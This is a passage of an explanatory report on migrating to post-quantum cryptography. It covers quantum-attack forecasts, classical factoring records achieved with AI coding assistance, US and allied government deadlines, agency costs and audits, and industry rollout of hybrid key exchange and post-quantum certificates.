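An attack gets closer both as engineers build larger quantum computers and as better algorithms reduce the size an attacker needs. Suppose the best suitable machine has 1,000 physical qubits, the attack needs a million, and machines double in size every two years. A forecaster who looks only at hardware will expect the attack in 20 years. If researchers also halve the number of qubits needed every two years, it will come in 10. Between 2012 and 2025, that number halved about every 16 months on average, though Gidney's comment suggests this pace can't last on the same kind of hardware.

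A quantum computer needs reliable qubits as well as enough of them. On Google's Willow chip in late 2024, errors in a stored logical qubit fell by a factor of 2.14 each time engineers widened its patch of physical qubits by two. The physical qubits were therefore reliable enough for error correction to work, but not yet for Gidney's design. Going from a width of 3, the smallest useful size, to 25 takes 11 such steps, which would reduce errors only about 4,000-fold and leave the error rate far above the required one in 10¹⁵. The attacker would need better physical qubits or much larger patches.

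IBM plans a machine with 200 logical qubits by 2029 and one with 2,000 in 2033 or later. Going by qubit count alone, the larger machine could run the attacks on both elliptic curves and RSA-2048. Companies have commercial reasons to publish ambitious roadmaps, so these dates are better read as targets than as forecasts. Even so, Google, which also builds quantum computers, has set a 2029 target for its own post-quantum migration.

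Sceptics such as Gutmann instead judge progress by the largest number a quantum computer has factored. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA, still lists that number as 21.

The largest number factored by a quantum computer is a poor measure of progress, because there is little reason to expect that record to rise steadily as the machines improve. Noisy qubits can run only short computations, so the record may stay near 21 while engineers work on error correction, and then rise quickly. By Gidney's figures, breaking a 1,024-bit key takes 742 logical qubits and 1.1 billion Toffoli gates, while breaking a 2,048-bit key takes 1,399 and 6.5 billion. A team that had just factored a 1,024-bit number would therefore need less than twice as many logical qubits and about six times as many gates to break the 2,048-bit keys in use today. An organisation that waits for larger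 factorisations before it migrates may get very little warning.

The sceptics have a stronger case when they question the assumptions. Gidney's calculation assumes that about 900,000 qubits all make errors at the same low rate and work together for days. Engineers have no comparable machine to test this on, and large machines may have faults that don't appear in small ones. A resource estimate gives the size of the machine needed but doesn't show that anyone will build it.

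### What experts expect

The longest-running survey of expert opinion comes from the Global Risk Institute and evolutionQ, a security company that Mosca co-founded. It began in 2019. The seventh edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, is dated March 2026 and includes answers from 26 experts in universities and industry. The experts estimate how likely a cryptographically relevant quantum computer is to exist within various periods, from 5 to 30 years. Each expert chooses a range of probabilities, and the report averages the lower and upper ends separately.

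Digital Watch's *Experts warn of potential quantum disruption to blockchain security* gives the two averages for ten years as 28% and 49%. The gap reflects the width of the ranges the experts could choose from, not a margin of error. *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years*, a news report on the survey, uses only the upper figure in its headline but gives both in the text. It adds that half the experts put the chance at roughly 50% or more.

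These estimates are higher than those in the previous edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024), which reported 19% and 34% for the same question. The upper figure in 2023 was 31%. Some of the rise is automatic, because "within ten years" ends a year later in each edition. In 2024 the upper average was 14% for five years and 34% for ten, so each extra year added about four percentage points. The three-point rise from 2023 to 2024 is no more than the later end date would produce, which suggests that the experts had not changed their minds about dates. The latest rise of 15 points is far too large to explain this way, so the experts now expect the machine sooner than they did in 2024.

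Twenty-six people is a small sample, and researchers who work on quantum computers may be more optimistic about them than outsiders. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) also discloses that Mosca's company, evolutionQ, sells products and services for quantum-safe security, which gives it an interest in the result. Mosca's own record is another reason for some caution. In 2015 he gave even odds for 2031, but the latest survey average is still slightly below even odds for the mid-2030s.

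*Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the risk to cryptocurrencies, gives lower estimates, putting the chance at about one in six by 2035, close to 30% by 2040 and about 60% by 2050. The disagreement makes no difference to many planners. The manufacturer in the previous section broke even when an early attack had a 5% chance, so it should start now even under the lower forecast. The choice matters more to an organisation whose data stays sensitive only briefly or whose migration is unusually expensive.

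### Factoring records on ordinary computers

Mosca defined z to include attacks by ordinary computers, and there is a public record of these attacks. In 1991 RSA Security published a list of numbers, each the product of two large primes, and challenged people to factor them. All the recent factoring records used the number field sieve.

A simpler related method shows how this one works. To factor 1,649, it squares numbers slightly above the square root of 1,649 and divides each square by 1,649. The square of 41 leaves a remainder of 32, and the square of 43 leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product, 6,400, is 80 squared. The product of 41 and 43 leaves a remainder of 114. The difference between 114 and 80 is 34, which shares the factor 17 with 1,649, and their sum is 194, which shares the factor 97, so 1,649 is 17 times 97.

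For a large number, the computer first collects billions of useful remainders, a stage called sieving. It then solves a very large system of equations to find a combination of them whose product is a square. Many machines can sieve at once without communicating, so sieving suits graphics processors (GPUs), the chips also used to train AI models.

The record for factoring RSA numbers reached 512 bits in 1999 and 768 bits in 2009. The team that set the 768-bit record extended the trend and thought it reasonable to expect that 1,024-bit keys would be similarly vulnerable within a decade, according to ScienceBlog's *New record in the area of prime number decomposition*. This was too pessimistic about RSA, because the record had reached only 829 bits by 2020. That computation took about 2,700 years of processor time, according to a comment quoted in Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020).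 The record then stood for more than six years.

The factoring record was broken twice in 16 days in September 2026. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit number RSA-260 on 3 September. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, by kjfriedo, summarises Lu's technical account. Lu started from CADO-NFS, the open-source program behind the 2020 record, and moved its most computationally demanding stages to GPUs. Cognition's AI coding agent, Devin, helped to write and speed up the code, tune the settings and organise the computation. The job took about 4,900 GPU-days over roughly two weeks and would have cost about $414,000 at the prices Lu used.

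On 19 September the security engineer Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit number with Anthropic's Claude and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). Anyone can confirm the result by multiplying them. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Claude adapted existing factoring software for GPUs here too, and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

Neither result needed new mathematics. Lu estimated that the work had cut the computation needed for sieving to about a tenth of what the best publicly known methods require. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the 2020 team, told Scientific American for *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that he expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation as the 829-bit number. The record moved two steps of that size, which is about as far as a tenfold saving would allow.

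A saving of this kind hardly affects RSA-2048. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that a 2,048-bit key is about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times harder to factor than RSA-896 and would take a trillion GPU-years. By the same formula, a 1,024-bit key is only about 30 times harder than RSA-896 and would take some 900 GPU-years, which a state or a large company could afford. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents have since reduced the cost of attacking 1,024-bit keys further, while 2,048-bit keys remain secure. An Anthropic paper of 30 November set off rumours that AI had broken RSA, but it concerned post-quantum algorithms and left RSA intact (Ferreira, 2026, *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*).

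### Why forecasters can partly measure z

Forecasting a quantum attack is easier than forecasting most technology because the algorithm already exists. Shor published it 32 years ago, so researchers can count the logical qubits and gates the whole computation needs and publish the count for others to check or improve. Engineers can measure their machines in the same units. When Google reports a lower error rate or IBM misses a target, forecasters can estimate how far current machines are from what the attack requires and revise their dates.

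This gives them a range of plausible dates, which is wide for three reasons. Researchers may find another way to greatly reduce the computing resources an attack needs, as they did in 2024. A new type of qubit may be much easier or much harder to produce in quantity than expected. And the public record includes only what people have chosen to attempt and publish. An agency with enough GPUs could have factored an 896-bit number years before Weis did, with no reason to announce it.

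Forecasters have nothing similar to count for a mathematical discovery that would let ordinary computers break RSA. They can't calculate how much computing an undiscovered algorithm would need. The public record offers no milestones either, since factoring RSA-2048 could keep requiring a trillion GPU-years until somebody publishes a better method. A planner can only guess roughly at this risk when estimating z, and the guess should probably be higher now that AI is producing new results in mathematics.

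Gidney agrees with NIST's draft plan to deprecate vulnerable systems after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, although he doesn't expect a quantum computer large enough to break them to exist by 2030. He explains, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

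## Government deadlines and how they were moved forward

The 2030 and 2035 dates that Gidney supports are part of a US federal plan that began in 2022 with a loose goal. In June 2026 the government gave its most sensitive civilian systems firm deadlines, four or five years earlier than that goal. The United Kingdom and the European Union have similar timetables. The US documents detail which systems must move first and by when, but they contain little reasoning for choosing those years.

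### The 2035 goal

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 10 (NSM-10) on 4 May 2022. *NIST's Roadmap* quotes its goal as "mitigating as much of the quantum risk as is feasible by 2035". The phrase "as is feasible" gave agencies a lot of discretion. They could hardly have promised more in 2022, because NIST had not yet finished the algorithms they were supposed to adopt.

Agencies therefore started by identifying which of their systems relied on vulnerable cryptography. The memorandum *Migrating to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Young, 2022) told them how to comply. Shalanda Young was then director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agencies' spending and sets many of their rules. Each agency had to name someone to lead the migration and report every year on its vulnerable systems. In December 2022 Congress passed the Quantum Computing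 Cybersecurity Preparedness Act, which requires OMB to make agencies rank their systems and plan the work. A new president can revoke a predecessor's memorandum but not a law, so the planning duty would survive a change of government.

The August 2024 standards gave agencies something to install but still no deadline for finishing. *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026*, a specialist's guide to the rules, describes the framework of the first four years as one that "told agencies to prepare but never told them when to finish".

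### Deprecated and disallowed

NIST's November 2024 draft of *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (IR 8547) proposed a timetable for withdrawing the old algorithms. An agency may keep using a "deprecated" algorithm at its own risk but may not use a "disallowed" one.

The draft *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, 2024) set different deadlines for keys according to their strength against ordinary computers. A 2,048-bit RSA key has a strength of 112 bits, so the best attack with an ordinary computer takes about 2¹¹² steps. A 256-bit elliptic curve has a strength of 128 bits. NIST would have deprecated 112-bit keys after 2030 and disallowed them after 2035. Keys of 128 bits or more would have stayed fully acceptable until the end of 2035 and then been disallowed without being deprecated first. Mike Gardiner, replying on the day the draft was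 published, found this odd and wondered why NIST did not deprecate everything in 2030 or 2033.

A better reason to object to the draft was that it would have given five more years of full approval to elliptic curves, which are easier for a quantum computer to break. The final version, which NIST (2026) announced on 27 October, deprecates both RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 at every approved key size, according to Ivezic (2026) in *NIST IR 8547 Final*.

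NIST kept the five years between the two stages to give lower-risk systems and older technology more time, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). An agency could therefore still use elliptic-curve cryptography for a low-risk system, such as cafeteria ordering, in 2033 if a responsible official accepted the risk, but not in 2036. The rules bind only federal systems, so private companies can ignore them unless they sell to the government or depend on suppliers that do.

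### The order of June 2026

On 22 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order that set firm dates, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026). The Federal Register lists it as Executive Order 14412, and NIST uses the same number. Some early reports used 14409, probably because the White House put that number on its web page.

The order covers two overlapping groups of civilian systems: high-impact systems and high-value assets. A system is high-impact if a failure of secrecy, accuracy or availability would cause the most serious level of harm on the government's three-level scale. A high-value asset is information or a system that the government has selected for extra protection under an older OMB policy. Agencies must migrate key establishment in both groups by 31 December 2030 and digital signatures by 31 December 2031.

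*US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026* gives two reasons why agencies get a year longer to replace signatures than key establishment. Key establishment is more urgent because attackers can already record traffic. Signatures also take longer to replace because an agency has to rebuild the chain of certificates behind them.

Much of the order lists shorter tasks. Each agency had 30 days to name a migration lead, who reports to its chief information officer and oversees the inventory and the plan. NIST must begin a trial migration of some of its own systems by 19 December 2026 and finish it by the end of 2027. Also by 19 December 2026, the council that writes federal purchasing rules must propose a rule requiring contractors to comply with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. The rule could extend the deadline well beyond government, since a large contractor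 will need its own suppliers to comply.

The order gave OMB 90 days to write detailed instructions, and OMB took two. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, repeats the old goal of removing as much quantum risk as feasible, but moves its date from 2035 to 31 December 2030. Russell Vought is OMB's director, and officials know the document as memorandum M-26-15. It divides the work into five phases:

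- In 2026 and 2027, agencies complete their inventories and plans.
- In 2027 and 2028, they run pilots and move the first priority systems.
- From 2028 to 2030, they change key establishment in all priority systems.
- In 2031, they change signatures in the same systems.
- By 2035, they finish everything else, taking account of risk and of what vendors have on sale.

Agencies treat the two groups of systems in the order as priorities, along with any other system that holds highly sensitive data or looks especially vulnerable to a quantum attack. Vought suggests looking for systems that use vulnerable public-key cryptography to control who can log in, or that hold data the agency expects to still be sensitive in 2030.

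The memorandum also requires crypto-agility, the ability to replace a cryptographic algorithm quickly without rebuilding the system. In practice, a program should read its choice of algorithm from a settings file, so that an administrator can change it without waiting for new software. Agencies must also support TLS 1.3, because its opening exchange can carry post-quantum keys. The deadline for this is 2 January 2030, a year before the key-establishment deadline.

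Mosca and Farrell favour hybrids of old and new cryptographic methods. Vought is less enthusiastic and calls them "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap", but agencies may use them after weighing the tradeoffs. Ivezic says products with hybrid key exchange will have a way to pass the government's product testing.

### National security systems and the purchasing gate

The order's deadlines and Vought's memorandum do not apply to national security systems, which handle classified information, intelligence or military operations. The NSA lists the approved algorithms for these systems in the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0).

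This list is stricter than the civilian rules. It requires the largest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA and leaves out SLH-DSA, the NIST signature standard that doesn't depend on lattices. It includes two other non-lattice methods, but only for signing software and firmware. If someone found a serious weakness in structured lattices, a civilian agency could switch its general-purpose signatures to SLH-DSA, while the owner of a national security system would have to wait for the NSA to approve an alternative.

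CNSA 2.0 also requires new equipment and software bought for national security systems from 1 January 2027 to comply with the suite, unless the NSA has made an exception. This rule takes effect years before agencies must stop using the old cryptography, and it keeps them from adding more of it in the meantime. It also puts pressure on manufacturers, who must sell compliant products by that date or lose the agencies' business.

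A presidential memorandum of 12 June 2026 made these rules easier to enforce. It gave a committee of the agencies that own national security systems the power to issue binding directives to all such agencies, including civilian departments. The NSA has since pressed these agencies to move even faster, as Hurst reports in *Where else does P-256 live?* (2026).

| US systems | What must happen |
|---|---|
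| Civilian high-value assets and high-impact systems | New key establishment by 31 December 2030, new signatures by 31 December 2031 |
| Other civilian systems | Full migration by 2035 |
| Department of War (formerly Defense) | Support for post-quantum cryptography by 31 December 2030 and use by 31 December 2031, with exceptions |
| National security systems, new purchases | Compliance with CNSA 2.0 from 1 January 2027, with exceptions |
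| National security systems, network equipment and software signing | Only CNSA 2.0 algorithms by 2030 |
| National security systems, cloud services, operating systems and specialised devices | Only CNSA 2.0 algorithms by 2033 |

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would put the defence department on a faster schedule for post-quantum migration.

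### A system bought in 2026 with a 15-year life

Suppose a civilian agency spends $15 million in December 2026 on equipment that encrypts the links between its regional offices. The equipment should last 15 years, until December 2041, so each year of use costs $1 million. It uses elliptic-curve cryptography to establish keys. The case files it carries must stay secret for ten years.

How long the agency can keep using the equipment in this form depends on how it has classified the system. The table below uses the forecasts in *Quantum Horizon*, which are lower than those of Mosca and Piani's experts. The 2045 figure is the midpoint of the study's figures for 2040 and 2050.

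| Old key establishment ends | Reason | Last file must stay secret until | Chance of a quantum computer by then | Value lost if the agency can't upgrade the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2030 | Deadline for high-impact systems | December 2040 | about 30% | $11 million |
| December 2035 | NIST disallows the algorithm | December 2045 | about 45% | $6 million |
| December 2041 | The equipment wears out | December 2051 | just over 60% | none |

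The earlier deadline halves the chance of exposing the last file compared with letting the equipment run its full life, but that chance is still not small. To avoid adding to the exposure at all, the agency would have to buy equipment that uses ML-KEM from its first day.

If that isn't on sale yet, the next best choice is equipment that can take new cryptography through a software update. Ignoring interest, the agency could justify paying up to $11 million extra for this in a high-impact system and up to $6 million extra in an ordinary one. The real premium is probably far smaller. If the agency buys equipment that cannot be updated, it in effect sets its migration time, y, on the day of purchase, because it must either wait for the equipment to wear out or throw it away early.

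A manufacturer's promise to update a product later may not be enough to meet the 2030 deadline. Federal agencies generally need cryptographic products that have passed a government testing programme, and *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026* puts the wait at 18 months or longer. If a manufacturer submitted its update in mid-2029, approval would come just as the deadline arrived, leaving no time to install it. The order requires NIST to speed up the testing, but according to the guide, testing capacity has not yet increased.

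By the same arithmetic, agencies can't meet the deadlines through normal replacement. An agency that keeps equipment for 15 years, until it wears out, would have had to stop buying vulnerable equipment at the end of 2020 to be rid of it by the end of 2035. For a 2030 deadline, it would have had to stop in 2015. Both dates fall before the standards came out in 2024.

If the equipment were for a national security system, the agency would have bought it a few weeks before the deadline. The purchase would be allowed but would make little sense, because network equipment in those systems must use only the new algorithms by 2030.

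### The UK, the EU and the G7

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published its migration timetable in March 2025, mainly for large organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. EU member states agreed a roadmap with the European Commission in June 2025. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, also issued general guidance, which eSecurity Planet's *G7 Urges Organizations to Start Post-Quantum Migration Now* (2026) reported in September.

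| Plan | Timetable |
|---|---|
| UK | Find vulnerable systems and draw up a plan by 2028, finish the highest-priority migrations by 2031 and the rest by 2035 |
| EU | Begin national plans and first steps by the end of 2026, finish high-risk systems by the end of 2030, then medium-risk systems and as many others as feasible by the end of 2035 |
| G7 | Start now by listing where cryptography is in use, ranking systems by risk, checking that vendors are ready and testing |

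*NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) lists the UK with Canada, Australia and Japan among governments that have set dates between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems. But the UK's 2028 date is only for finding vulnerable systems and planning, so a British department could meet it without replacing anything.

In *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, Ivezic (2026) counts dates in 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep setting earlier ones. A bank or manufacturer operating in several of these jurisdictions will usually have to plan for the earliest date that binds it, since running different cryptography in each country would be expensive.

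The similar dates are weak evidence that many governments have separately estimated when a quantum computer will arrive. Allied governments consult one another and buy from the same manufacturers, and the US order requires the Secretary of State to encourage other countries to adopt NIST's algorithms. Once the largest buyer has chosen 2030 and 2035, other governments have practical reasons to stay close to those years, whatever they think about quantum hardware.

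### How the dates relate to x, y and z

The shelf life of secrets, x, has clearly influenced the order of work. Key establishment comes before signatures, and data that will still be sensitive in 2030 comes before data that won't. *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026) relays the same advice from NIST, that systems protecting long-lived secrets need earlier attention. Once a system is on the priority list, though, x no longer affects its deadline. A high-impact system whose secrets expire after two years has the same deadline as one whose secrets must last for 50. The inequality would put the second system's deadline 48 years before the first's, which for any plausible z means decades ago.

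NIST estimates that the migration time, y, is 10 to 20 years. Counting from August 2024, migration would finish between 2034 and 2044, so meeting the general target of 2035 requires nearly the fastest pace in this range. Priority systems have only a little over six years from the same starting point. They are a small part of the total, which helps, but they include some of the oldest and most complicated government systems. NIST warns, in a passage Coker quotes, that the deadlines "leave little margin". The government seems to have picked the date first and then asked agencies to fit y to it.

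*US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026* points out that none of the June documents estimates the time to attack, z, which is how long it will be until a cryptographically relevant quantum computer exists. It argues that the difficulty of migrating now matters more to the timetable than the physics does. Vought comes closest, writing that progress "may yield" such a machine in the coming decade.

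Even that vague statement is hard to reconcile with a 2035 deadline for every system. If a quantum computer that can forge signatures could arrive within ten years, it could arrive while agencies still rely on those signatures. Moving the deadlines for the most important systems to 2030 and 2031 makes this much less likely for them.

No achievable deadline would have been early enough to protect long-lived secrets. *Quantum Horizon* forecasts a one-in-six chance of a quantum computer that can break the old encryption by 2035. If the government had accepted that risk, but no more, for secrets that must be kept for ten years, agencies would have had to finish migrating by 2025, barely a year after the standards came out.

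Budgets and purchasing cycles have more clearly shaped the requirements. Vought tells agencies to build the upgrades into cloud moves, software updates and hardware replacements they have already planned, and to start by replacing or retiring systems that cannot be upgraded. Chief financial officers must include the cost in each year's budget request. The deadline for ordinary systems depends partly on what vendors offer, and the whole order applies only as far as Congress funds it.

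Governments seem to have chosen which systems go first based on the threat, but set the pace by what agencies can buy and install. A separate date for every system, calculated from its own x, would be more accurate, but manufacturers could not plan products around thousands of dates. With a single date, the whole market knows when demand will arrive, which shortens y for everyone. The drawback is that an agency with 50-year secrets may see 2030 and conclude that it can wait four years. It should treat 2030 as a final deadline and migrate those secrets as soon as it can.

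### Costs and progress so far

In July 2024 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director estimated that moving the government's priority systems to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, in 2024 dollars. The estimate was rough and excluded national security systems. Neither the order nor Vought's memorandum replaces it, although both shorten the schedule it assumed. Spread evenly over 11 years, the total is about $650 million a year. If most of the work now has to happen in the five years from 2027 to 2031, it is about $1.4 billion a year, before any extra cost for rushing or for scrapping equipment early.

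A better estimate should be possible soon, because Vought required every agency to submit a migration plan, including the money and staff it needs, by 22 October 2026. The quality of those estimates will depend on how well agencies know their own systems, and the most recent audit is discouraging on that point.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked whether 24 large agencies kept a yearly inventory of vulnerable systems, had identified the funding they needed and had tested the new algorithms. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), published in October, finds that no agency had fully done all three. FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026) adds that only one had fully done any of them.

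Most of the inventories left out some high-impact systems or high-value assets, which are the systems with the 2030 deadline. Others lacked basic details such as the operating system. Agencies told the auditors that they were short of people who understand cryptography and of tools to search for it automatically. One department has more than four million devices on its unclassified networks. The $7.1 billion estimate is probably too low because it drew on agencies' early figures, and agencies don't budget for systems they haven't listed.

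GAO did the audit between February 2024 and September 2025. That September, it sent agencies a confidential version with 89 recommendations, and the public version came later. Twelve of the 23 agencies that received recommendations agreed with them, and only one openly disagreed with any. The audit was done before the order, when agencies had no firm deadline, so some have probably improved since. It still shows that three years of planning rules had achieved little without a firm deadline.

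Some of the help agencies need will arrive late. The order requires two agencies to define a standard "cryptographic bill of materials", a machine-readable list of the cryptography inside a product. An agency could use these lists to fill in much of its inventory automatically, but the guidance is due in March 2027, five months after agencies had to submit their plans. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that similar lists of software components have proved hard to standardise and keep up to date. NIST's trial migration, which other agencies could learn from, does not have to finish until December 2027, three years before the first deadline.

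## How companies are replacing encryption on the internet

While federal agencies were still listing their systems, a few technology companies replaced much of the key establishment on the web. Their progress is a better measure of migration time, y, than NIST's general estimate of 10 to 20 years, and it shows how much y varies. Most people's web connections now use post-quantum key establishment, but websites still prove their identity with the old signatures, and some devices will keep the old cryptography until their owners throw them away.

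### Hybrid key establishment

The new method in most browsers, X25519MLKEM768, combines the elliptic-curve method X25519 with ML-KEM. When someone opens their bank's website, the browser's first message contains two public keys, one for each method. The server answers the X25519 half with its own public key. For the ML-KEM half, it creates a secret, encrypts it with the browser's ML-KEM key so that only the browser can recover it, and sends it back. The browser and server now share two secrets, which they join end to end and use to derive the AES keys.

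Mosca and Farrell favour hybrids because an attacker has to recover both the classical and the post-quantum secret to read the session. trackr.live's *CNSA 2.0 and the PQC Migration Reality Check for 2026* treats hybrids as the normal way to protect traffic in 2026, no longer as a compromise.

Companies could introduce hybrids gradually because the browser sends the server a list of the methods it supports. If the server doesn't support the hybrid, the two fall back on X25519 and the page still loads. The main drawback is the size of the keys. An ML-KEM public key is 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for X25519, so the browser's first message often no longer fits in one network packet. Some older network equipment mishandled the longer message at first, but its makers could usually fix that in software.

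| Company | Post-quantum key establishment |
|---|---|
| Google | First test in Chrome in 2016, on by default in desktop Chrome from April 2024 |
| Cloudflare | Preparation from 2019, on for all customers' websites from October 2022 |
| Signal | Start of each conversation from September 2023, later key changes from October 2025 |
| Apple | iMessage from March 2024, web connections on iPhones from September 2025 |

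All four companies deployed the change through software they already updated regularly. Signal and Apple had the easiest task, because each writes its own messaging app and runs the servers behind it, so neither needed another company's agreement. Cloudflare sits between visitors and its customers' websites, so it could upgrade its side of the connection for every customer at once, but it then had to wait for browsers to support the new method. PPC Land links the rapid growth in use to the major browsers turning the method on by default.

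### How much traffic is protected

In December 2026, 73% of the connections people made to Cloudflare's network used post-quantum key establishment, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). The share was 52% in November 2025 and just over 65% in April 2026, when Cloudflare (2026) published an earlier count. Growth slowed from about 13 percentage points in those five months to about 8 in the next eight. Many of the people who haven't switched probably use old phones and browsers, and will switch only when they replace their devices.

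The share of requests that use post-quantum encryption is lower when bots are included. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026*, which uses Cloudflare's data, puts it at 57% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 32% a year earlier. Bots make more than a third of all requests, so their software seems to be well behind people's browsers.

These figures cover only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare. Cloudflare often fetches the page from the customer's server over a second connection, which may still use the old method. It now tests which methods each customer's server supports and prefers a post-quantum one where it can, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS45*. An undated survey by F5, a network-security company, found hybrid support on only 8.6% of the million most popular websites. The share of connections can be high even when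 the share of sites is low, because a few very large sites carry much of the traffic, but F5's count may also be out of date.

Cloudflare spent three years preparing its migration before it switched hybrids on, and the share of connections using them took another three years to pass half. After seven years, about a quarter of people's connections still lack protection, even though this was the easy part of the migration.

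### Why signatures take longer

Post-quantum signatures are large. The smallest version of ML-DSA produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, while an ECDSA signature on a 256-bit curve takes 64. Google Chrome engineers point out that a secure connection often relies on more than five signatures and two public keys, because the certificate and the public logs that record it each add their own signatures. Five signatures and two keys take under 500 bytes with elliptic curves and about 14,700 with ML-DSA, and the browser would need all of them before it could show the page.

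Browser makers and certification authorities plan to avoid most of this with Merkle Tree Certificates. The authority keeps a long list of websites and their public keys. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each entry, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until a single fingerprint depends on the whole list. The authority and another trusted party sign only that last fingerprint, which the browser downloads in advance. A website proves that it is on the list by sending the neighbouring fingerprint at each level, which lets the browser redo the calculation.

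With a million entries, the proof takes 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The website's own key and signature bring the total to about 4,400 bytes, less than a third of the size without the tree. A browser that hasn't downloaded the latest fingerprint needs a longer certificate that includes the large signatures.

Google says Chrome and Cloudflare have tested the design on real traffic, with an ordinary certificate backing every connection in case something failed. GeekRadar reports that Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue the new certificates by the end of March 2027, but Chrome won't trust those certificates until it approves Cloudflare as an issuer.

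Hybrid key establishment protects a connection as soon as both ends support it, but post-quantum certificates don't protect a website from forgery until browsers stop accepting the old certificates. If a browser still accepts ECDSA certificates, an attacker with a quantum computer can forge one for a bank, even if the bank has switched to a post-quantum certificate. In an April report on Cloudflare's plans, SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that the old methods must be switched off and that companies must then replace any passwords and other secrets those methods exposed. Browsers can't reject old certificates until nearly every website has switched, so a bank that is slow to switch can prolong the risk for others.

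Hardware is even slower to migrate, because some devices check new software with a fixed key, called a hardware root of trust, that the maker can't replace. Google says Android 17 includes ML-DSA signatures, but an electricity meter or factory controller from 2020 may have no such upgrade. In Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*, Sharon Goldberg of Cloudflare suggests that industries with such equipment send its traffic through a quantum-safe tunnel. A newer device in front of the old one would encrypt everything that leaves the building. This protects the traffic, but the old device would still accept a forged software update from anyone who could deliver one.

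The products on sale follow the same pattern. *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a 2026 review of post-quantum products by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The review found that suppliers were shipping key exchange while signatures lagged. Cloudflare's upgrade to IPsec, a protocol companies use to link their offices, for example, changed key establishment and left signatures for later. A federal agency could therefore buy much of what it needs for its 2030 deadline before it can buy what it needs for 2031.

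Buyers in regulated industries have fewer choices. Encryption Consulting, which sells migration services, wrote in mid-2026 that no cryptographic module validated under the current US government standard offered the new post-quantum algorithms in its approved mode. Peter Bentley of Patero, another company in this business, told CyberScoop that "PQC-enabled" becomes a marketing label if customers don't know where their cryptography is. Both companies profit when customers worry about this, but MITRE, which sells no such product, found the same gap in digital signatures.

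### Google's 2029 target and Cloudflare's change of date

Google announced on 25 March 2026 that it would complete its migration to post-quantum cryptography by 2029. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* cites progress in quantum hardware and error correction, as well as lower estimates of the resources needed for factoring, as the reasons. EFF, a US digital-rights group, attributes the new date to two papers that it considers a big jump in the technology.

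Google also made authentication, which depends on signatures, its first priority. It argued that signatures have to be ready before a quantum computer exists. Cloudflare infers that Google fears such a machine could arrive as soon as 2030. That is possible, but Google had a simpler reason, since Chrome already used hybrid key establishment and signatures take longer to replace. The owners of the first quantum computers may also gain more from forging one important signing key than from decrypting recorded sessions one by one.

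Google hasn't finished protecting its traffic from attackers who record it now to decrypt later, either. Mascellino (2026), in *Google Targets 2027 for First Major Post-Quantum Security Milestone*, reports that Google's cloud business aims to address that risk by 2027 and has wider goals through 2028. In December, the company repeated the 2029 date in *Moving to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

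Cloudflare set the same target in April 2026. On 3 December, the day after US agencies warned about weaknesses in current cryptography, it brought the target forward to 2027. Cloudflare (2026) says AI-accelerated research has made the work more urgent. The target covers Cloudflare's own products and infrastructure. The company will also require critical suppliers to protect its data, but it can't make every website do the same.

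In April, Cloudflare planned to finish its migration in about three years and nine months, but in December it allowed only about 13 months for the remaining work. It had made far too little progress in between to explain the difference, so the April plan must have included a lot of slack. A company's first estimate of y, its migration time, depends partly on how much money and attention it decides to spend. Cloudflare hasn't yet shown that it can meet the new date, and a hospital that depends on equipment suppliers can't shorten its schedule in the same way.

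### How long it took to remove SHA-1

SHA-1 is a hash function that certification authorities once used in almost every web certificate. An authority signs a certificate by signing its hash, a short fingerprint of the contents. If an attacker can make a harmless certificate and a fraudulent one with the same fingerprint, the authority's signature on the first also works on the second. In February 2005 the mathematician Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues announced a way to find matching fingerprints in fewer than 2⁶⁹ steps. SHA-1's designers had intended this to take 2⁸⁰ steps, about 2,000 times as many.

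| Date | Event | Time since February 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | NIST tells US agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 by the end of 2010, and later allows use until the end of 2013 | 1 year |
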